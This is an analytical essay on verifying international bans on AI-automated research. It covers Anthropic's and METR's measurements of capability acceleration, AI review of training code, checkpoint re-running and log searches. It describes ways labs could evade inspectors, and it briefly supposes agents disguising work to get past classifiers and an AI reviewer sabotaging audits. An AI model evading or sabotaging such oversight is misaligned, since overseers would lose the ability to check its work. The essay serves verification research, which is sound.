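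Anthropic looked for the cause of the jump because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. A doubling for any other reason doesn't count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the tests the company ran before announcing the model in April, notes that hiring, better tools or more computation can also raise the pace.

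Anthropic therefore uses the pace of improvement mainly to rule out a large speedup from AI. If its models aren't improving any faster, AI is probably not accelerating the research much. If they are improving faster, researchers still have to find the cause.

Ruling out causes this way can fail because a shortfall in one input can hide a gain in another. Suppose the lab in the invented case declares twice the computation but uses only 1.2 times as much, and makes up the difference with a forbidden training method. The new model would score about as well as expected from the declared computation, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

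### The slope ratio

Anthropic's measure is the slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. To calculate it, the company starts with a table of scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. The company then fits the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to the whole table, which gives every model a score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with the public index.

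For the trend, Anthropic takes only its own models, each in its highest-scoring configuration, and drops any that didn't advance the company's frontier. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the slopes:

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

No place for the break is obviously correct, so Anthropic tried each of the three models that preceded Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier slope is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later line, which has very few models on it.

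The slope of a line through so few models also depends heavily on dates. Suppose a new model scores 10 points more than one released two months earlier. The rate is then 60 points a year, four times an earlier rate of 15. If the company had released the same model a month later, the rate would be 40 points a year and the ratio 2.7. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. A verifier would do better to use the date training finished, since a lab can choose its release dates.

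Anthropic checked the result by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models and refitting the data. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in one part of the card, but says in another that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Presumably the bend stayed upward but varied in size. Anthropic also repeated the calculation for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. The last point on a chart can easily look like the start of a new trend, so this checked whether Mythos Preview was unusual.

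Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the old trend, with large error bars, and that it didn't know whether later models would continue the new trend. Most of the benchmarks in its collection were below the model's level, and METR has a similar shortage of hard tasks. Anthropic got the error bars by repeating the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in the collection, but not how it would change with a different collection. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones its teams regularly track, and admits that this is also a selection.

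In an inspection, the lab and its accuser would both have an interest in which benchmarks and breakpoint were used. With the same models, the lab could defend a ratio of 1.86 and the accuser a ratio of 4.3. The verifier would therefore have to choose the benchmarks and the breakpoint before anyone saw the new model's scores.

Measuring how far a new model lies above the old line is simpler, because it doesn't require a second line. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. The line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead (5.8/13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

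So whatever made Mythos Preview more capable had not improved every model Anthropic was building. The scores are consistent with a better training method that came too late for Opus 4.7, or with a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the staff behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic says this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, although it gave outside reviewers more of them. The interviews cover only gains that somebody could trace to an advance, and they rely on researchers' accounts of their own work.

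Anthropic's policy is about automation, so a human discovery is the innocent explanation for a capability jump. But if an agreement banned work on frontier capabilities, a human discovery that put a model five months ahead of trend could itself be the violation.

Anthropic also points out that the measurement is backward-looking. People built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so even if AI caused the bend, it was those models that did so. This is a fair reason not to conclude that Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold, but it has no bearing on whether AI caused the bend.

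Anthropic's argument also drew on productivity estimates from its technical staff, who reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on average (a geometric mean). Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up less than twofold, because promising ideas still have to be tested at scale, which takes computation. It estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

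Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gets a higher figure. He estimates that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress about 1.75 times. The two estimates are easier to compare with a simple formula, in which u is the productivity gain and e is how strongly progress responds to it:

speedup of progress = uᵉ

Anthropic's estimate implies that it takes a 40-fold gain to double the pace of progress. In that case, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure implies an e of about 0.40, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on staff estimates of their own productivity and on e, which nobody has measured well.

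Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In other cases, reconstructing the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. The company acknowledges that it mostly checked claims in the model's favour, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

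In deciding on the threshold, though, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's everyday experience with the model. They had used it extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

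Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Catching up with other companies

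One company's models can start improving faster while the field's pace stays the same, because the company may only be catching up, which doesn't require new research. Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 points a year and one company is 6 points behind them. Two months later, it releases a model that is level with the best. The company has gained 8.5 points in two months, a rate of 51 points a year, but the industry's rate is still 15.

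Naam, the critic of METR's charts, converted Mythos Preview's score to the scale of the public index, where the model looked much less exceptional, which would fit the catching-up explanation. The writer Todd noted that outsiders thought the model was on trend on the public index, while on Anthropic's version it looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Someone replied that both readings used the same data points, which came from Anthropic. Epoch AI had not published its own score, so the argument was about how to convert one scale to the other. Only a few shared benchmarks connect the two scales.

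Greenblatt suggested instead that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pre-training. That would be a real gain, but not necessarily the start of a faster trend, because progress in later models could return to the old rate. It might also explain why Opus 4.7 stayed near the old trend, if that model came from an older or smaller pre-training run.

AI progress has accelerated before for reasons that had nothing to do with automated research. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to progress since 2023 and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated, and the best fit was two separate lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. An inspector who had put all of these models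 on one chart would have seen the acceleration and might have looked for a change in how labs do research, even though much of it came from a new kind of model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the summer, outsiders had argued about the jump for months without seeing most of the evidence. METR examined it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

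uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, lists further material, including data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. This is close to what an inspector might ask for under an agreement, except that Anthropic had volunteered it.

The Indian Express reports that METR knew three of the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), he says one could argue for that view from the released models alone.

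METR put the break at October 2025 and again used the AECI. Its results depended on which models it included and how it analysed them:

| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation, with the unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
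| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one, at 1.9 times the old pace. The figure for all developers was 1.4, so Anthropic may have been partly catching up. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so including their models distorts the comparison.

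The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. According to uncutnews.ch, METR also gave reasons why the judgement could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models became in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team did not fully agree.

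### From a faster pace to its cause

METR got the 1.9 figure from the scores but had to look elsewhere for the cause of the capability jump, because the scores would have been the same whether a person or an agent had thought of an improvement.

METR began with computation, for which it had records. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was still using more computation each year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and growth at a steady rate would have kept the scores on their earlier trend. In terms of effective compute, the acceleration therefore had to come from better methods or data. An inspector with the same records could repeat this step fairly mechanically.

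Finding out who or what had improved the methods was much harder. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since staff were using the model in February 2026 and much of the research behind it must have been done by late 2025. If both accounts are right, the cause changed during the year while the scores kept rising, and a single slope ratio for the whole year averages over the two periods.

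Much of the publicly described evidence on AI's role comes from Anthropic's staff. They told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

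Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. Even if the 12-fold gain were real, its effect on overall progress would depend on e. Progress would be 1.6 times faster with the e implied by Anthropic's April estimate and 2.7 times faster with Greenblatt's. METR's estimate of 2 lies between them.

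Output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line was as good as the older code and that the code was no wordier, which are strong assumptions about code written by AI. He says others at METR disagree with him. Even if researchers produce twice as much, progress doesn't necessarily double, for the same reason that a fourfold gain in productivity didn't double it in Anthropic's calculation.

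METR had stronger evidence than polls and lines of code, but much of it is secret. The 80% figure is a judgement METR made after seeing all of this material, and outsiders cannot recalculate it from the scores.

### Whether Anthropic and METR disagreed

In its public risk report, released in August before METR had finished, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR saw, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

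METR said more bluntly elsewhere that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic published its next figure in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz gives as a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

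These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI causes, while METR's headline figure is the total acceleration from all causes. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level if the causes add, or about 1.7 times (2^0.8) if they multiply. On METR's central estimates, then, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but AI alone accounted for slightly less than a doubling.

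The margin is far too small to rely on. AI's share would be a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 if the total acceleration were 3, which wouldn't surprise METR, and about 1.2 if it were 1.3. The August report also concerned models from mid-July, while METR's judgement is for October, when staff had newer models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

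An agreement that used a threshold of this kind would have to state whether the limit applied to the total pace or only to the part due to AI, and over what period. A limit on the total pace would be much easier to check, but it would also apply to a lab that had sped up merely by hiring more people. Anthropic's policy deliberately avoids this.

### The evidence nobody else could see

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster.

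This would be an even bigger problem between rival governments. To explain a capability jump, a lab may have to describe the method that caused it, and the inspector's home country might want that method. A verifier could keep the details confidential, as METR did, but then the governments receiving its findings would have to trust its judgement. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

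Some doubt would have remained even with more openness, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to fit it together. METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computation, that might stop the acceleration within a year, and found no significant ones. But according to uncutnews.ch, METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an inspector who left after two weeks might have reported something quite different.

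## What training code shows about the research behind it

METR could not determine from benchmark scores what Anthropic had changed in how it trained its models. An inspector can find this out more directly by reading the training code. In the invented case, the lab declared no new methods. If the training code contains a method nobody knew when the agreement began, that declaration was false, no matter how many of the 8 points came from the method.

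### How a code review would work

Scher proposes two kinds of review. In the broader one, an AI screens all the code at a declared lab, including research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. The narrower one checks that every algorithm used in training runs on monitored clusters was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out a procedure for the narrower kind. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the lab's government reports all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China check on site that the code uses only whitelisted methods, and both countries' inspectors must approve in writing before training starts. The lab can make small changes during the run if the verifier approved them in advance. Inspectors may not carry data out of the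 building.

Inspectors could still remember a good idea they saw in the code, so Scher suggests having an AI read the code and report only compliance findings. The AI would follow the program from the command that starts it through every settings file and library, check each method against the list, and report any that are not on it. An inspector might learn that a run used an unlisted training algorithm without learning how the algorithm works. Software companies already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws in code, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted.

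The methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 illustrate how such a review might go. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind their pre-training and gives a date for each. If an agreement had begun at the start of 2023 with a list of every method published by then, 14 of the 36 would not have been on it.

If a lab switched to RMSNorm, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, the reviewer would pass the change, because RMSNorm dates from 2019 and would be on the list. The reviewer would pass it even if RMSNorm was new to this lab and improved the model.

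Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, would be a clear breach. A language model normally stores a large set of numbers for each earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. DeepSeek's method stores a much smaller compressed set instead. The reviewer would find extra compression layers that nothing on the list describes.

Rotary position embedding, a method from 2021, is a harder case. It marks each token's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent the token, and a setting called the base frequency controls how slow the slowest rotations are. In September 2023, researchers at Meta raised that setting from 10,000 to 500,000, which helped models handle long texts. The lab would say that it had adjusted a setting of a listed method, and only a single number changes in the code. Barnett counts the change as an innovation in its own right. The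 experiments behind it took about 10²² FLOP, roughly 250 times as much as those in the original transformer paper, so it's hard to argue that no research was involved.

### Why hidden research should surface in a large run

About half of Barnett's innovations were possible with no more than eight H100 chips, which fit in one server. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, that server would cost around $250,000. Their draft agreement lets anyone keep fewer than 16 H100s outside the declared facilities, so a group could do this sort of research on hardware that no inspector visits.

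Eight H100s couldn't train a large model. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so eight would take two weeks. They would need almost four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the largest run the agreement allows and a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

This is the basis of Scher's case for reviewing training on monitored clusters. A group that developed a new method on a hidden cluster would have to submit its code to train there. Inspectors would then check a limited number of large runs instead of trying to find every server.

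The case is stronger for methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. But that pattern may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. If an agreement stopped the scaling, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a few chips, and those might never need a monitored cluster. Barnett also expects researchers with less computation to turn to methods that need less of it.

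His "half" has other weaknesses. He counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, not failed attempts or later tests at scale. He therefore probably underestimated how big and noticeable the real projects were. But researchers who were trying to stay hidden could have used fewer resources. He also left out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

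The computing capacity used to develop innovations has been roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and most of the experiments would run on clusters large enough to monitor. But Barnett's data come from years when leading labs had plenty of chips, so the trend is a weak basis for planning inspections.

### Tying the code to the checkpoint

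All of this assumes that the lab submits the code it used. It could submit an old program containing only approved methods and train the model with a different one. A hash deposited in advance wouldn't rule this out, because it wouldn't prove that the submitted code produced the checkpoint.

Checking that the lab's records agree with each other doesn't show that a result is true either. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report back to its source file. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own files, but none of the 25 in which Dong had written the same false result into the log, the results file and the report. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It could do this because the calculations were small, whereas nobody can work out by hand what weights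 a training run should produce.

A verifier can link training code to a model's weights by re-running parts of the training. The verifier picks a few stretches of the run at random, restores the checkpoint from the start of each, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether this produces the next saved weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) showed this working on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, at least two million times smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

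Re-running would miss methods that are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, an important group that includes 13 of Barnett's 36 innovations. FlashAttention, for example, performs the same calculation in an order that suits the chip better. A lab could train with a secret faster version and submit the slow, well-known one, and the re-run would match apart from rounding errors. Inspecting the checkpoint wouldn't reveal the switch either, because the weights would be practically the same. The best clue would be chip records showing that the run finished much sooner than the declared code could have. Anthropic gives its new models a speedup task that produces improvements of roughly this kind, so a lab running many agents could have many of them.

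### Who keeps the list, and what counts as new

Under the draft agreement, the verifier maintains the whitelist, and the United States and China can each veto changes to it. Writing the first version would be difficult because labs already use methods they have never published. A list of only public methods would put most frontier labs in breach on the first day. Requiring each lab to add its own methods would give the verifier, which is run by rival governments, a catalogue of the industry's trade secrets.

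A sealed deposit might avoid this problem. Each lab would deposit a signed copy of its code when the agreement began, much like the code ledger Scher suggests, and the AI reviewer would compare later code with both the public list and that lab's deposit. The deposit could stay in the lab's own building. The lab could then keep using its old secrets, but could use a rival's only if they were in its deposit too.

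The draft restricts research that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. A reviewer can't determine whether research would do either by reading code. Somebody would have to train models of several sizes with and without the change. The whitelist is cruder, but it doesn't require the verifier to run these tests.

Reviewing settings before the run also makes disputes less serious. The lab that wants a higher base frequency would ask first, and at worst it would face a refusal or a delay. A training program can have hundreds of settings, so requiring a ruling on every change would be unworkable. The list could instead give an approved range for each important setting, and the lab would ask only if it wanted to go outside that range.

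The draft doesn't count methods that improve results without changing the model's weights, such as better prompting. It presumably wouldn't count a new harness either, though the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a harness can change a score more than a new model does.

### How reliable AI reviewers are

The available measurements mostly concern bugs. Dong had an AI auditor read short programs written by another company's model. The auditor read each program eight times, and Dong counted the program as flagged if the auditor found a serious fault in any reading. Tests hidden from the auditor determined which programs were faulty.

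| Code under review | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose functions | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem given as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The same scientific code, with one step given as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |

In the last two rows, the same auditor read the same programs, and changing only the description of the task cut false alarms by almost half. On the general-purpose functions, adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions raised the number of faulty programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. Two governments could therefore agree on a reviewer and still disagree about how to word its instructions.

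The faulty general-purpose functions were hard cases, since they had already passed one set of tests. Recognising an unlisted method may also be easier than spotting a subtle bug. But Dong's analysis of the misses suggests that reviewers would struggle with disputable changes. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 faulty functions, and two AI raters judged that the written specification didn't settle the right answer for 44 of them. A vague entry on a list of methods would leave a reviewer with much the same problem.

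*SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models could find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree, which is closer to the inspector's problem. The best models found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. When the models had only the code, performance dropped by 19.2 percentage points on average. A lab should therefore have to submit a written description of its methods with its code, although a dishonest lab would write a misleading one.

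False alarms make it harder to keep a lab's code secret. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 changes to its training code in a year, and 5 of them introduce a forbidden method. At the rates in the table's last row, the reviewer would flag three or four of those 5 and about 358 of the other 995. If only the findings leave the lab, the inspector receives about 360 of them and can't tell which are correct. Someone the lab and the verifier both accept would have to go in and read the flagged code, which would give up some of the secrecy that made the AI reviewer attractive.

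In these tests, too, no one tried to fool the auditor. Scher worries that a lab could manipulate the reviewer, that the reviewer could sabotage the process, and that outsiders might not be able to confirm that the right review ran every time. A lab could split a new method across a dozen files with uninformative names, or hide it in a library that the reviewer sees only in compiled form.

It is also unclear whose model should review the code. In Dong's scientific tests, the model that had written the code caught faulty programs at a rate 46.9 percentage points lower than the outside auditor did. It also raised fewer false alarms and ran with different settings, so the gap doesn't prove that models are lenient with their own work, but it is a good reason not to let a lab's own model approve the code that its agents write. A reviewer that both governments trusted would be better, but Scher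 and Thiergart say that mutually trusted AI systems depend on favourable developments in the technology.

A verifier could at least test its reviewer before relying on it. It could give the reviewer the list as it stood at the start of 2023 and training code that uses some of the 14 later innovations, then count how many the reviewer flags. The result would somewhat overstate the reviewer's ability to spot unfamiliar methods, because a current model's training data covers all 14. Test code containing newly invented methods would be a harder and fairer test.

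### What the final code leaves out

Training code contains one version of each method and one value for each setting, but not the failed versions or the experiments that led to the version that worked. Re-running the code can't recover these, and Nguyen and colleagues state that their system doesn't verify how a scientist arrived at a training procedure.

Logs are better than code for detecting selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compared AI auditors that saw only the finished paper from an automated research project with auditors that also had its logs and code. The second group identified faulty research practices much more accurately. Logs were particularly useful for catching a system that ran many experiments and reported only the favorable results, because they also contained the unreported results.

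The final code also won't reveal where an idea came from. The same forty lines could have come from a new public paper, a rival's stolen code, a hidden cluster, or an agent that was told to make training faster. The whitelist makes this irrelevant to whether the run is allowed, but it matters a great deal for what the inspector does next, since a hidden cluster would be a far more serious discovery than one unlisted method. The code's history may help. Methods developed in the open usually leave clumsy early drafts behind, so one that arrives in the repository complete and working on a single afternoon deserves some questions. (A lab that had copied it from a paper would have a good answer.)

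Under Scher and colleagues' draft, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector doesn't have to prove intent. Purpose still matters for permitted work, because the draft allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. But the code that trains a diagnostic model could be nearly identical to the code that trains a general assistant, so an inspector would learn more from the training data.

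Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish everything they do with a set share of their computing power. This would avoid much of this classification, because no one would have to maintain a list or trust an AI reviewer. Auditors would still have to check that the published code is what ran on that share of the chips.

Publication spreads whatever it exposes. That is tolerable in a scheme meant to slow companies down, because companies have less reason to look for discoveries they must give away, but it is poorly suited to an outright ban. The draft agreement forbids publishing prohibited research, so a lab whose agents accidentally found a much better training method would have to keep it secret from everyone except the inspectors.

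## Are capability jumps stronger evidence than logs?

A verifier has to decide how to divide its staff's limited time between testing models and searching logs. That decision depends on which kind of evidence better separates labs that broke the rules from those that didn't.

### The case for each

The main argument for testing models is that a research ban exists to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, and a test measures capability directly. A lab can split a forbidden project into ten thousand jobs that each look like maintenance and give them to agents that don't know what the work is for. If the project succeeds and the lab uses the result, its next model will still be more capable than it should be. Testing also needs relatively little access. Scher considers it useful when inspectors can see little of a lab's work, for instance because governments wouldn't agree to anything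 more intrusive.

A measured gain is also fairly easy to write a rule around. Choussat and Khoja suggest measuring how much post-training improves a model. Inspectors could then use the gain as a clear criterion for blocking the model's deployment, or for banning the kind of training environment that produced the gain. This would avoid some of the trouble with baselines, because the checkpoints from before and after post-training come from the same run and inspectors can test them in the same harness.

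Choussat and Khoja, however, rely much more on records. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Inspectors could have AI agents search all these recordings. They think an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

Logs also exist from the first day of a project, when a testable model may be months away. They include failed experiments. If a model improves, the logs may record the experiment that led to the improvement and who approved it, information that testing the model can't provide.

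Scher takes a middle position. The draft agreement he works from limits both computation and research, so a capability gain would mean at least one had advanced. But he says measured performance can "only indicate a need for further investigation", because both the predictions and the tests are unreliable. He lists 12 measures for declared labs in rough order of priority. AI review of code comes first, keeping records for inspectors to request comes tenth, and testing for unexplained gains comes eleventh.

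His low ranking of records applies to files that a lab hands over on request. He prefers classifiers that read everything going into and out of the lab's models as they run, and counts them among the best methods for declared labs. Many companies already use such classifiers to block other kinds of misuse, so they could easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover every chip, and an agent might disguise its work to get past them.

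### A comparison in numbers

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how often it appears in violations compared with compliant cases. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of inspections concern a lab that has done forbidden research. A capability jump, meaning an unexplained gain above some agreed size, appears in 60% of the violations and 10% of the compliant cases. A log search raises a flag in 50% of the violations and 5% of the compliant cases.

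The likelihood ratio is the rate among violations divided by the rate among compliant cases, so it is 6 for a jump and 10 for a log flag. To update the probability of a violation, the inspector uses:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19. A jump raises them to 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%. Out of 4,000 inspections, 200 would involve a violation and 3,800 would not:

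| Finding | Violations | Compliant cases | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 120 | 380 | 6 | 24% |
| Log flag | 100 | 190 | 10 | 34% |
| Both, if independent | 60 | 19 | 60 | 76% |
| No capability jump | 80 | 3,420 | 0.44 | 2% |
| No log flag | 100 | 3,610 | 0.53 | 3% |

On these numbers, a log flag is stronger evidence than a jump because logs raise fewer false alarms, even though they catch fewer violations. Neither is enough for an accusation, since about three in four labs with a jump would be innocent, as would about two in three with a log flag. The absence of a jump is weak reassurance, lowering the probability of a violation from 5% to about 2%. Some violations never improve a model, and a low test score is weaker evidence than a high one.

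Fairly small changes in these rates would reverse the ranking. The ratio for log searches would fall below 6 if they wrongly flagged more than 8.3% of compliant cases instead of 5%, or if labs learned to hide their work well enough that a search caught fewer than 30% of them. The first could easily happen. In Dong's tests on scientific code, from the previous section, an AI auditor at its more careful setting flagged about 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones, a ratio of only about 2. A flag from a log reviewer that did no better would raise the probability from 5% to about 10%.

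The wording of the agreement probably matters more than either of these. In the example, 10% of compliant labs have jumps because the agreement lets them retrain their models and clean their data. Under a complete halt on training, a compliant lab could do little to raise a score except improve its harness. If only 1% of compliant labs had a jump, the ratio for a jump would be 60, the same as for both findings together in the table. Capability tests are therefore most useful under the strictest agreements, while logs matter more when an agreement permits a lot of ordinary development.

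The starting probability matters as well. If a whistleblower's report had already raised it to 30%, the same jump would take it to 72%.

Counting a jump as simply present or absent also ignores its size. Let x be the unexplained gain in index points. Suppose that it averages 0 points in compliant labs and 5 points in labs that broke the rule, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of s. The likelihood ratio is then:

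likelihood ratio = e^((5x − 12.5)/s²)

In the earlier case of the retrained model, 4 or 5 of the 8 points remained unexplained. With x = 4.5 and s = 3, the ratio is about 3, and the probability of a violation rises from 5% to 14%. Halving the error to s = 1.5 raises the ratio to about 85 and the probability to 82%. At present s = 3 is more realistic, because the measurement error assumed earlier for the two models already gives a standard deviation of about 2.6, before adding any uncertainty about what the declared inputs should have produced.

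### When the two findings share a cause

The 76% figure is valid only if the two findings are independent among violators and among compliant labs, and often they won't be. For example, replacing a training dataset could give a compliant lab both a better model and logs full of unusual experiments. If compliant labs with a jump received a log flag 25% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for both findings together would fall from 60 to 12. The probability of a violation would then be 39%, barely more than for a log flag alone.

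Inspectors can cause the same problem. Someone who already knows that a model has made a suspicious jump will probably read an ambiguous job less charitably, so flagging that job partly counts the jump twice. The person who decides whether a job was permitted therefore shouldn't know about the jump, though the person who chooses which logs to search may need to.

### Violations that tests or logs would miss

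If forbidden research fails, only the logs are likely to show evidence of it. The same is true when the research succeeds and the lab keeps the result for later. Suppose an agent finds a method that halves the cost of training, and the lab records it in a page of notes but doesn't use it in any model until the agreement lapses. Every model that inspectors test in the meantime would look normal.

Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Their small size also makes them easy to hide. He suggests international search warrants, since researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no country has yet used that power.

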